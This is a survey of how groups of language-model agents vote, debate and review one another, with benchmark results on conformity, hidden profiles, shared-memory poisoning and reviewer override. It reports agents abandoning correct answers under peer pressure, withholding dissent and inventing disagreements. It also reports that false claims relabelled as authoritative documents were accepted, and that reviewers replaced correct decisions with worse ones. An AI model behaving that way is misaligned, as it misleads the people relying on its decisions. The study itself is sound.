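Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with three votes to two each for B and C, even though four of the seven agents think A is the worst explanation. In head-to-head comparisons, B beats A by four to three and C by five to two. This makes B the "Condorcet winner", an option that beats every rival head-to-head. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It also picks B, with 9 points to 6 each for A and C.

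A won the plurality vote because B and C split the votes of the agents that reject A. Without C on the list, its two supporters would have voted for B. Agents often write the options themselves, and copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so two wordings of one proposal can easily split its support. Merging duplicates before the vote prevents this.

Other rules have other weaknesses. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Here B and C tie for last place, and whichever one remains after the tie-break wins. The Borda count can reject an option that a majority ranks first. If three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6.

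Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. For example, three agents might rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the group compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order determines the winner. C wins if the group starts with A and B, A wins if it starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with A and C. A lead agent that sets the order could therefore choose the result without casting a vote. If three agents ranked three options at random, a cycle like this would occur about once in 18 times.

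In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. He imposed two conditions. If every agent ranks X above Y, the group must too, and the group's order of X and Y may depend only on how the agents order those two. He proved that the only rules that satisfy both conditions make one agent a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

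With only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings, so a rule that adds up scores can avoid it. But then a score of 8 has to mean the same thing to every agent, which it did not at Agents4Science. If a question has a right answer, a designer can measure how often each rule produces it.

### How the rules perform with language models

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting. They built GEDI, a module that applies other voting rules, and tested it by having ten agents, all running the same model, rank the possible answers to multiple-choice questions.

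On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen GPT-4 agent was right 75.6% of the time. Plurality voting raised this to 82.5%, and five more elaborate ranking rules all scored 81.9%. With three larger open models, voting added less than a percentage point. The choice of rule hardly mattered on this test, probably because ten copies of a model usually agree on a first choice, and the rules pick different winners only when first choices split. Three agents gave most of the benefit, and most rules stayed accurate until four of the ten agents voted at random.

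GEDI also included an agent that read the ten ballots and then made the decision alone. With GPT-4, it scored 82.1%, no better than counting the votes. Random ballots misled this agent even though it could see the question. When the researchers substituted them for the real ballots, GPT-4's score fell to 70.9% and Qwen2 72B's fell to 39.5%, compared with 69.7% for a single Qwen agent.

*AgentCDM*, a later paper by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, casts doubt on even the modest gains from voting. It tested five models on three benchmarks. Single agents averaged 65.9%, and the six voting rules averaged between 65.8% and 66.0%. GPT-4 alone scored 84.7% on MMLU in these tests, so there may have been fewer occasional errors for voting to correct.

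The same researchers gave the deciding agent a procedure from intelligence analysis, in which it lists competing hypotheses, checks each against the evidence, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. This raised the average from 66.0% to 67.9% without any training. A decider trained to use the procedure reached 77.5%, but its training used the same benchmarks. Another small model, already good at reasoning, reached 74.5% with the procedure and without that training, so a large part of the improvement may come from having a decider that can solve the problem itself.

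### Voting and consensus

Agents can also talk before they decide. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents with different expert personas discuss each question, and compared seven ways of ending the discussion. Under the three consensus rules, the agents stopped once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. The researchers ran the agents on two sizes of the model Llama 3, and the table gives the scores for the smaller, Llama 3 8B.

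| Dataset | Kind of task | Single agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning about a text | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning in several steps | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

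Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. Voting's advantage on reasoning averaged 13.2 points, but almost all of it came from two of the three datasets. The advantage was 26.4 points on the murder mysteries, 13.1 on SQuAD and 0.2 on StrategyQA. Consensus did better on the SQuAD questions that the text doesn't answer, perhaps because agents that must agree are slower to accept an invented answer.

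Voting groups had to discuss for three rounds before voting, while consensus groups stopped after 1.42 rounds on average, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference in their results. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, and more agents slightly raised it.

Approval voting lets each agent support any number of answers. The agents were so agreeable that they often supported all of them, and in 59% of cases the group never reached a decision. Agents like these need a voting rule that forces them to choose between answers.

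### Why debate adds little to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares two procedures to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. In one, five agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. In the other, they vote on their first answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks when every agent could read every other agent's answers.

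| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

A benchmark of simple arithmetic accounts for all of Qwen's deficit after two rounds of debate. Accuracy on it fell from 99% in the first vote to 76% in the vote after the debate. Without that benchmark, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate. Llama does better with voting whether or not the benchmark is included. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with both methods on the two benchmarks used to test it. So debate gained the agents little or nothing here, but the evidence that it harms them is weaker than the overall averages suggest.

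Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief works like an urn. Suppose the urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, so it is right 70% of the time. After reading five answers, it adds a matching ball for each. If all the agents have the same belief, 3.5 of the new balls will on average be for the right answer. The urn then holds 10.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 70%. In general, with $a$ right balls, $b$ wrong ones, $n$ new answers and $p = a/(a+b)$, the expected new share is

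$$\frac{a+np}{a+b+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Any one debate may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but the average change is zero.

As agents debate, their answers become more alike, which can remove the benefit of voting. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If debate makes them unanimous without making them more accurate on average, their final vote is right only 70% of the time.

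The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so good reasons persuade them no more than bad ones. Choi and colleagues also tested dropping this assumption by preventing any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it. With Qwen, accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 82.9%. An ordinary group can't protect right answers this way because nobody knows which ones are right, but a group with a reliable check can, as the Fermat groups could with Lean.

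### Shared mistakes

A plurality vote can pick the right answer even when most agents are wrong, depending on how often the wrong agents agree with each other. Suppose four of nine agents find the right answer. It wins if the other five split three to two between different mistakes, but loses if all five make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

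Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make several good models look wrong together. But the pattern still counts against mixing models as a way to get independent votes. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Three excellent models may therefore be less independent than three mediocre ones, though they may still make a better committee because they make fewer mistakes.

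### Giving in to other agents

Seeing each other's answers can lead agents to share more mistakes than they did at the start. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open models to answer questions alone, then asked again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model switched from its correct answer to the wrong one it had just read.

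| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA (hard science) | SimpleQA (short facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, so dropping them was reasonable. But of the answers that had survived one wrong peer, a unanimous group of four still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Larger models were no less likely to switch than smaller ones. Models switched most often on subjects they were weak in and on facts they couldn't work out by reasoning. A peer that claimed certainty changed their answers less often than one that simply stated its answer.

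Making agents more stubborn does not solve the problem, because an agent in a group should also accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how often a model that was wrong adopted a correct answer from its peers. The strongest published remedy, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of correct MMLU answers it kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of useful corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. All five remedies that demanded an immediate answer had some version of this tradeoff. Only having the model reason through the question before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and only on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same tradeoff as the others.

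An agent's answer also depends on who the other agents appear to be. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models seven identical wrong answers attributed to peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when labels placed them in another group. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups had this effect. When a peer from the other group gave the correct answer, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4%.

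When the models reasoned before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. Current models usually reason, so the figures for immediate answers probably overstate the problem today. Soffer and colleagues showed the models only wrong majorities, so they didn't test whether a model would also ignore another group when that group is right. A designer who mixes model families to get different mistakes can avoid this risk by hiding which model wrote which answer.

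Discussion can also erase differences between agents that a designer built in deliberately. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had three agents represent patient access, providers' workload and the efficient use of a clinic. Each rated the importance of waiting, idle time and overtime. In all 12 combinations of agent and clinic conditions, the agent at first gave its own concern more relative weight than the others did. After three rounds of exchanging scores and arguments, this clearly remained true in only one combination and had clearly reversed in three. Averaging the first scores would have kept the differences, since it moves every agent the same proportion of the way towards the mean. The agents ran a very small model, so larger models may keep to their roles better.

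### Deliberative Collective Intelligence

A more formal discussion might avoid some of these problems. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI) for four agents. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for new possibilities, the Challenger attacks assumptions, and the Integrator combines the results. Each agent must label every contribution as one of 14 types of move.

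| Purpose | Moves | Likely failure without them |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | Frame, clarify, reframe | The group solves the wrong problem |
| Generating | Propose, extend, spawn a sub-session | The first idea wins |
| Criticising | Ask, challenge | Nobody tests the proposals |
| Integrating | Bridge, synthesise, recall a sub-session's result | The group ends with a list of separate views |
| Handling evidence | Ground in evidence, update one's position | Agents sound certain and never revise |
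| Deciding | Recommend | The discussion never ends |

A move also has a stated purpose and target, so a challenge identifies the proposal it criticises. Software rejects a badly formed move and prompts the agent to try again. The roles are less strict because they exist only in the agents' instructions. A Challenger may make proposals, and Prakash warns that agents can drift out of their roles in long sessions.

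A session has five phases: the group agrees on the question, the agents think separately, they respond to one another, they turn the results into a few options, and they close the session.

1. Each agent privately submits its view of the problem, its ideas and its concerns.
2. The system merges duplicates and keeps at most five options, which guards against the split vote that elected A in the earlier example.
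3. The agents support, challenge and revise the options. A new option can enter only before a cutoff, and only if it is different, plausible and linked to evidence.
4. The agents score up to three finalists on agreed criteria.
5. The session ends if one option leads clearly, has enough support, or faces no fatal objection. Otherwise the agents return to step 3.
6. If the rounds run out, a fallback procedure picks a winner.

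In step 4, the system multiplies each score by the agent's confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the criterion. A wrongly confident agent therefore gets extra weight, a risk that a simple vote avoids.

A session always terminates because its rounds and sub-sessions are limited. The default limit is two rounds, sub-sessions can go only two levels deep, and all of them together can use at most 50 rounds. The fallback first selects the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. If there is a tie, as in the three-agent cycle, it tries two further methods. If they fail too, the Integrator prevents deadlock by choosing between the top two options, and no other agent can veto the outcome.

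Each session produces a "decision packet" containing the chosen option and the reasons for it, unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence, the next steps, and the conditions for reopening the decision. If the group has chosen a database, for example, one condition might be that traffic exceeds the level the agents assumed. Someone reading the record a year later can check that assumption without repeating the discussion.

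### The 45-task test

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, including software design, policy, risk analysis and some routine decisions. All the agents ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode off. A newer Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10, with the method that produced each result hidden.

| Method | Average quality | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 3,809 |
| Four independent answers, with a judge choosing the best | 8.78 | 31,987 |
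| Several attempts by one model, keeping the best answer | 8.65 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 237,565 |
| Free debate among four agents | 7.75 | 9,458 |

DCI used 62 times as many tokens as the single agent and produced worse answers. On a sample of 20 outputs, judges from OpenAI and Anthropic also ranked it below the single agent and above free debate.

DCI scored 0.95 points higher than free debate on the 40 non-routine tasks. More than half of this advantage came from the ten software design tasks, where free debate did very badly. On the five tasks chosen because experts would disagree about them, DCI scored 8.15, below free debate at 8.24 and the single agent at 8.87, even though a procedure for preserving dissent ought to help most there. On routine decisions, DCI scored only 5.39, against 7.88 for the single agent, partly because the agents invented disagreements about simple questions.

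DCI beat the single agent on one kind of task, scoring 9.56 to its 9.25 on five tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives. The single agent had the full problem, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when each agent holds evidence that the others lack.

Prakash also removed parts of the protocol to see which mattered. The average was slightly higher when the roles, the typed moves, or the decision procedure was removed. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the reduced versions ran on only 25 of the tasks, so the test can't show whether any part helps or hurts. About half of the sessions with the full protocol ended in the fallback procedure.

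The decision record is the best argument for the protocol, since every DCI session produced one and the other methods rarely did. But the other methods weren't asked for a minority report, and a single agent could write a list of objections in a few hundred tokens. The single agents listed more objections than DCI (7.3 per task against 3.8) and more risks (10.5 against 4.3). A minority report appeared in 98% of DCI sessions, including nearly all the routine ones, so readers learn little from its presence and have to judge each objection on its merits.

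The dissent might mean more if it came from different models. In a small trial, a group of two Gemini and two GPT-4o agents scored 8.71 on five software design tasks, compared with 8.13 for the all-Gemini group on ten tasks. That is about what the single agent achieved.

### When discussion is worth paying for

If every agent has the same information and the question has a definite answer, a designer should start with independent votes. Three to five agents are usually enough, and the voting rule matters less than making sure no agent sees another's answer before it votes. If the agents share a mistake, they need a test, a source or a tool that could prove them wrong, because neither more votes nor discussion will fix it.

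Discussion is more promising where a good argument can change the outcome. In mathematics and programming, an agent can often check a step that another agent proposes, so the urn model's assumption that reasons don't count doesn't hold. This may partly explain why teams did better than independent agents on Lattimer and colleagues' mathematics problems. Discussion can also help when agents start with different evidence, or when the options need work before anyone can sensibly choose between them.

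A full deliberation may also be justified for a decision that people will have to defend or revisit, such as a change to a hospital's admission policy, because the record is useful even if the choice is no better. But it makes sense to ask a single agent for the same record first, since the 45-task test gives no reason to think that four copies of one model would write a better one.

A group can combine the methods by voting first and discussing only the close votes. At the token counts in Prakash's test, collecting four independent answers every time and deliberating on one task in ten would use less than a quarter of the tokens needed to deliberate on every task. A three-to-two vote is an obvious case for discussion, but unanimity among copies of one model is a poor reason to skip it when a mistake would be serious. The group should also record the first votes, because a unanimous result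 after a discussion doesn't show whether five agents found the same answer or four gave in to the fifth.

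## Decisions in which no agent holds all the evidence

Voting corrects occasional mistakes when all agents have the same information. If the evidence is divided among them, each agent can judge its own part correctly and still vote for the wrong option. Agents can share what they know through discussion, but in experiments groups have usually left decisive facts unmentioned and done much worse than a single agent that had all the facts. Procedures that make agents report their own facts have closed much of this gap.

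### Why discussion favours what everyone knows

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates it with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven arguments favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing, so the group should choose A. Everyone knows all four arguments for B but only one of those for A. The other six are split among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three arguments for A and four for B, and prefers B.

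Shared arguments come up more often in discussion because more people can mention them. Suppose each person mentions each argument they know with probability 0.3. An argument that all three know comes up with probability $1-0.7^3 \approx 0.66$, and an argument that only one person knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, each person learns only 1.2 new arguments for A and ends up with 4.2 for A against 4 for B. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which can easily shift the result towards B when the counts are this close.

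Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president, giving each member only part of the evidence. Each member read two of the best candidate's eight good points and all four of his bad ones. For one rival, each member read all four good points and only one of the four bad ones. The groups tended to choose whoever most members had favoured before the discussion. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 such studies, in which groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

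Repetition makes this worse. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), people rated applicants for a shared flat on a 100-point scale. An applicant with six good qualities and two bad ones scored 60, and one with three of each scored 46. When a recording repeated the weaker applicant's good qualities and the stronger one's bad ones, the weaker applicant scored slightly higher, 56 to 55. The weaker applicant still scored higher, 60 to 55, when listeners were warned to ignore repetitions.

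### Groups of agents with scattered facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one further fact:

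- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No single fact looks decisive, so an agent has little reason to think the other agents need to hear it.

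Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The researchers selected most of the tasks so that agents would fail before talking, but nothing in the selection made them fail afterwards. On 18 of the tasks, they also tried different procedures:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
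| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Full disclosure is practical only when each agent has a few facts. An agent that has read a thousand pages has to choose what to pass on, so the third procedure is more useful in that case. In each of its two rounds, every agent states one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

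Asking agents to share evidence was less effective than building disclosure into the procedure. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy from 23.3% to only 46.7%. Appointing one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven. However, the tasks differed between group sizes, and most sizes had only a few tasks.

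Anthropic found a similar gap with newer models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Single agents with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

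### Speaking up against a majority

Some agents keep quiet because they disagree with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when a few agents with the right answer can win over a group that is almost entirely wrong. Let $c$ be the probability that a dissenting agent states the majority's answer instead of its own, and $a$ the probability that it then adopts that answer. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. Each round multiplies the correct minority by

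$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

so the minority grows only if $c$ is below $\gamma/(\gamma+a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, this threshold is about 0.55. If dissenters hide their views more often than that, the right answer dies out.

In tests with nine models, groups whose rate of hidden dissent was further above the threshold gained less from discussion, a pattern that was clear on three of four benchmarks. Telling models to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent. Models that reason before answering hid their dissent less often, but they mainly shared evidence for their own answers, much like people in hidden-profile studies. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. The formula tracks only opinions, and the tested groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than it predicts. They recovered when agents revealed hidden facts.

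A program that directs the discussion can try to bring those facts out. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller checks after each message whether the agents disagree and whether they have become confident on weak evidence. It can ask the agent with the most unusual view to explain itself, or ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. Across 12 models, this led to more accurate decisions than having the agents speak in a fixed order. But the system tries every possible request before choosing one, so the agents write several messages for each message that enters the discussion.

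### Sixteen cards and four rules

Han goes further and replaces the discussion with a shared record. The puzzle has 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with one clue, such as "the answer is neither K nor E". No card is enough to solve it. Worker agents copy their cards into a standard form, and another agent gives the final answer. The four rules that make up an institution in Han's definition then look like this:

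| Rule | Symbol | In the card puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see and report what | $\rho$ | Each worker receives certain cards and reports what they say |
| Which reports count as evidence | $V$ | A report counts only if it matches the worker's card |
| How evidence changes the record | $U$ | Accepted reports go into one table of clues |
| What the deciding agent sees | $\Phi$ | The table |

If $r_t$ stands for the reports that agents make at step $t$ under $\rho$, and $p_t$ for the shared record, then

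$$p_t = U(p_{t-1}, V(r_t))$$

and the deciding agent sees $\Phi(p_t)$. A failure at any of these steps can spoil the decision, however well the deciding agent reasons.

Han varied the first rule by changing the number of workers and the number of cards each received. In the two smaller arrangements, several workers could receive the same card.

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Trials in which the table left one possible answer | Correct decisions |
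|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 35.7% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two cards per agent, the deciding agent always had to guess among the remaining answers. Twelve well-chosen cards were nearly always enough to identify the answer because the clues overlap.

These agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. With complete routing, they beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points when the larger model made the same number of calls without the rules. The larger model's calls drew on the same cards, but nothing ensured that all the clues were brought together. The small model won because it had a complete table to work from, so the result is little evidence of how well a small model reasons.

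The puzzle also makes the second rule look easier than it is. A checker that can compare every report with its card already has access to every card, so it could fill in the table without any workers. In practice, a worker might read a long log and report one line. Checking that line takes much less work than reading the whole log, but the checker can't tell from it whether the worker missed a more important line.

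### False reports and unreliable sources

A shared record spreads mistakes as easily as facts. In another of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate all preserved the mistake because they counted the reports without checking them. When the rules allowed only reports that matched the underlying record, the small model beat the larger one by 68 points.

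To test the check on its own, Han gave the deciding agent a fixed set of reports and changed one so that it was false but correctly formatted. Comparing the reports with their sources gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only their format. Accuracy was still 6.7 points lower than with a set that had never contained the false report, but the deciding agent received identical text in both cases, so this difference must be chance, which is unsurprising with only 30 trials per condition.

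Matching a report to its source works in these puzzles because the sources are true. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some sources are false. Six agents wrote to a shared memory, and another agent answered questions from that memory alone. If the memory contained a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97 to 99% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so almost as often as the small models.

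One defence is to require two independent sources and count copies as one. This rule admitted 12 to 31% of the false claims but only 5 to 13% of the true ones, probably because many true claims also had a single source. Even with perfect detection of copies, it admitted false claims that came from two separate sources. A rule that admitted only claims from authoritative sources, such as an official register, did better, with the answering agent giving false answers 6 to 9% of the time. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as a register document, the agent adopted it in 70% of cases.

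Another option is to send doubtful claims to a person. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) tested this on 120 possible memory entries, mostly from agents' logs. Only 3.2% of the entries the system admitted were unsafe to keep, compared with 37.1% under a simpler rule, but the system sent 69% of all entries to people. Among 133 entries from other coding agents, human reviewers found none that the system should have admitted automatically. Many were routine test output or notes about a single task.

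Sometimes an agent can't check the source and has to judge whether to trust whoever is reporting. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the deciding agent that a scout might lie. The scouts' areas overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

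Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help in this test but hurt in a hidden profile, where the group has to believe one agent against an apparent consensus, so a single level of trust can't suit both. In this test, however, other scouts had seen the same area and contradicted the liar, whereas the other members of a hidden-profile group don't have the lone agent's fact. A record of who could observe what would therefore let agents discount a contradicted report without dismissing an unconfirmed one.

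### When a stronger model makes the rules unnecessary

Rules can appear to help just because they add model calls or tidy up the text. Han therefore tested the procedures with their key signal broken as well. In one task, credentials show which agent's evidence to use on which subject, and in the broken version they are uninformative. If the procedure helps just as much with useless credentials, the credentials don't explain the improvement. A rule for replacing outdated observations did poorly on this kind of test. It beat its broken version by 15 points for two models and 30 for a third, and only the 30-point difference was clearly more than chance.

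In a simulation with dishonest reporters, auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Penalties had no effect, however severe, if the audit couldn't identify a false report. Whether language models respond to such penalties is still unknown, because the Llama and Mistral agents in a live trial reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

The quality of the evidence mattered more than its presentation. In another experiment, auditing a quarter of the reports raised accuracy from 46.7% to 80.0%, while reorganising the accepted reports made no detectable difference. In a separate test, accuracy was 6.7 points lower with a structured display than with the same passages in a simple ordered list.

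Han then gave three stronger models the raw records for the tasks involving credentials, outdated observations and dishonest reports. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from working rules and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, because it could work out the same information from the raw records. Each condition had only ten trials, but newer models are even more capable, so rules that only organise what the deciding agent can already see will probably become less useful.

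The card puzzle was not among these three tasks. A better model can infer more from the cards it has, but it can't use information that other agents haven't shared. Mythos 5 was the best model in both of Anthropic's tests, but its groups still scored about 15 points lower than a single agent with all the facts.

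## When a reviewing agent may overrule or stop another

A group that has gathered all the evidence can still discard a good decision at the last step, when one agent reviews another's choice. The harm a mistaken reviewer does depends on its powers. The first agent may ignore a reviewer that can only advise, but a reviewer with a veto can block the decision, and one with override authority can replace it with its own. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured the effect of override authority by keeping the reviews fixed and changing only the rule for when they took effect.

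### The same reviews under two rules

In the main task, an agent chooses one of seven policies for seven imaginary people, each of whom loses more the further the policy is from their ideal. The agent has two duties, in order. It must keep one protected person's loss below a limit, and among the policies that do so, it must choose the one with the smallest total loss. Every proposal is therefore in one of three states:

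- **Correct:** it respects the limit and has the smallest total loss.
- **In violation:** it breaks the limit.
- **Compliant but not the best:** it respects the limit, but another compliant policy has a smaller total loss.

Ali planted 96 proposals in each state. A reviewing agent read each one and filled in a form with the relevant figures, a judgment on whether the proposal broke the limit, and a recommended policy, which could be the one already proposed. Under broad override, the recommendation became the decision whenever software could read the form. Under an evidence gate, software also checked the form against the task's data, and the recommendation became the decision only if the form correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not.

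A second task was to choose the portfolio of public projects with the greatest benefit among those that stayed within a budget and covered enough of a protected group. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of best possible decisions was with the gate than with broad override.

| Task | Reviewer | Correct | In violation | Compliant but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3 8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
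| Policy | Mistral Small 24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen3 8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral Small 24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy task, broad override replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones, whichever model did the reviewing. The gate kept all 96 and repaired almost as many violations. It helps in the first column and hurts in the last because it forbids any change to a compliant proposal. Only the sizes of these effects are empirical, and they depend heavily on the reviewer's skill. Choosing among the seven policies at random would have kept about 14 correct proposals, and these reviewers kept 11, so almost any rule that restrained them would have looked good.

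They were much better at portfolios. Mistral found the best portfolio in 84 of the 96 cases where the proposal was compliant but not the best, and the gate blocked all 84 improvements. But Mistral also worsened 39 of the 96 portfolios that were already the best, apparently because it treated a request for review as a request for changes.

### How common each kind of proposal is

The gate's overall effect is an average of its effects in the three states, weighted by how often each occurs:

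$$\Delta = \pi_C\,\delta_C + \pi_V\,\delta_V + \pi_U\,\delta_U$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of proposals in a state, $\delta$ is the gate's effect there, and $C$, $V$ and $U$ stand for correct, in violation, and compliant but not the best. Suppose there are no violations and Qwen reviews policies. The gate then wins if

$$88.5\,\pi_C - 2.1\,(1-\pi_C) > 0$$

which means that more than 2.3% of proposals are correct. For Mistral the threshold is 6.6%. On portfolios, where the reviewers had more to contribute, it rises to 46.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Mistral.

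Ali also let the models write their own policy proposals. Qwen produced 8 correct ones, 14 violations and 74 that were compliant but not the best. From these counts, the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points from the gate, and the measured gain was 6.3. Mistral produced 4 correct proposals, 3 violations and 89 that were compliant but not the best. The formula gives a loss of 2.1 points, which matches the measured loss, though a loss that small could be chance. A designer could therefore measure a reviewer on planted proposals and estimate which rule suits a real workload, provided the real proposals resemble the planted ones.

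The formula counts only best decisions, so a missed improvement and a broken limit count equally. Where violations are dangerous or illegal, the gate may be worth having even if it scores worse on this measure. With equal numbers of portfolios in each state, the gate raised the share of compliant decisions by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral, because reviewers with broad authority sometimes replaced a compliant portfolio with one that broke a limit.

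### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. In a further test on the policy task, the reviewer had to choose between retaining the proposal, replacing it, and escalating if it couldn't verify the comparison. Only "replace" changed the decision. There were 48 proposals in each state, and without the gate the results were:

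| Outcome | Qwen3 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals made worse | 0 | 48 |
| Violations replaced with a compliant policy | 27 | 47 |
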